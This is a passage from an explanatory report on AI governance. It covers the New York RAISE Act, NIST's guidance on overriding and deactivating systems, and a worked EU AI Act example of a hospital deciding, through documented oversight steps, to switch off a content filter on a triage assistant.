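New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law in many respects but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Auditors could check whether the safeguards a developer describes were actually running, which reporting alone does not establish. They would need records from the running system as well as the published framework.

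The California and New York laws apply to companies that develop the most powerful models. They would not require a hospital, a school or a small software company to document a filter it had switched off.

### NIST's guidance on failing and stopping

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and applies to organisations of every size. It recommends that organisations show before deployment that a system is safe and can fail safely, particularly if someone makes it operate beyond the limits of its knowledge. It also recommends that they monitor the system in real time and measure how quickly people respond to failures.

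Under another part of the framework, the organisation should have a way to override, disengage or deactivate systems that behave in ways inconsistent with their intended use, and the people responsible should know that this is their job. This goes a little further than the EU's stop button, because it covers the decision as well as the mechanism. To use the mechanism, the organisation also needs a list of every place where the system runs, which OpenAI apparently lacked in July 2026.

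NIST's framework doesn't set deadlines or specify what to record when a safeguard is disabled. It is useful mainly as a checklist for organisations outside the EU and for those in the EU that want to prepare before December 2027.

### A hospital turns off a filter

Suppose a public hospital in the EU buys a triage assistant in January 2028. Nurses enter a patient's symptoms, and the assistant suggests how urgently a doctor should see the patient. A content filter blocks text about violence and self-harm, so the assistant sometimes gives no answer about patients with stab wounds or overdoses. The emergency department wants to switch the filter off.

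Emergency patient triage is a listed high-risk use, so the duties already apply. The hospital's first step is to read the instructions for use. If they allow the system to run without the filter provided that a nurse checks every suggestion, and the provider's conformity assessment covers this, the hospital remains a deployer. It can switch the filter off once it has arranged those checks.

If the instructions require the filter to be on, switching it off would violate Article 26 and would probably make the hospital the provider. If they don't mention the filter, the hospital should ask the provider in writing whether the assessment covers switching it off. It may be better for the provider to adjust the filter to accept medical descriptions of injuries. Until it does, nurses can triage the affected patients without the assistant.

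The table shows the main duties if the hospital remains a deployer.

| Situation | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Provider | Describe foreseeable risks and the necessary oversight in the instructions |
| Before the filter goes off | Hospital | Assign trained supervisors with authority to override or stop the assistant, and update its fundamental rights assessment if the change makes it out of date |
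| While the filter is off | Hospital | Monitor the assistant and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Signs that the assistant may endanger patients | Hospital | Suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay |
| Death or serious harm linked to the assistant | Hospital | Immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority |
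| The same incident | Provider | Report to the authority within 10 days for a death or 15 days for serious harm to health |

Under the EU AI Act, public bodies and private organisations providing public services must prepare a fundamental rights assessment before first using most Annex III systems. It describes who could be harmed, how people will supervise the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The organisation must update it if the supervision changes. Otherwise, the Act does not clearly require a hospital to record its decision to switch off a filter. The log may show when the setting changed, but Article 26 does not require anyone to record who approved the change, why, or when the filter should be switched back on. The hospital should record these details anyway, because an investigator would ask for them.

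The hospital must also tell patients that it uses the assistant to help make decisions about them, and inform staff and their representatives before introducing it. The Act doesn't specifically require the hospital to tell either group that a filter is off. But the nurses who supervise the assistant need to know, because they can't properly understand its limits otherwise.

The assistant may also count as a medical device. Its provider would then follow the conformity procedure for devices, and most reports of patient harm would come under device rules instead of the AI Act. The hospital should find out which authority to contact before the change. If the hospital can't reach the provider after a serious incident, the provider's reporting duties pass to the hospital.

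The duty to suspend use applies even if nobody has been hurt. Suppose that in the second week a nurse notices the assistant has rated two overdose patients as less urgent than they were. She corrects both ratings, and neither patient is harmed. This is probably not a "serious incident", which requires harm such as death or serious injury. But two similar errors in a short time are good reason to suspect a risk, so the hospital should suspend the assistant and notify the provider and the authority.

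The safe state here is ordinary triage by nurses, so the department needs enough staff on each shift to return to it at once. Before anyone turns the filter back on, the hospital should save the settings, the logs and the exact software version. Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must not alter the system in ways that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authorities. The hospital would be wise to take the same care after a near miss, since the errors may have had nothing to do with the filter.
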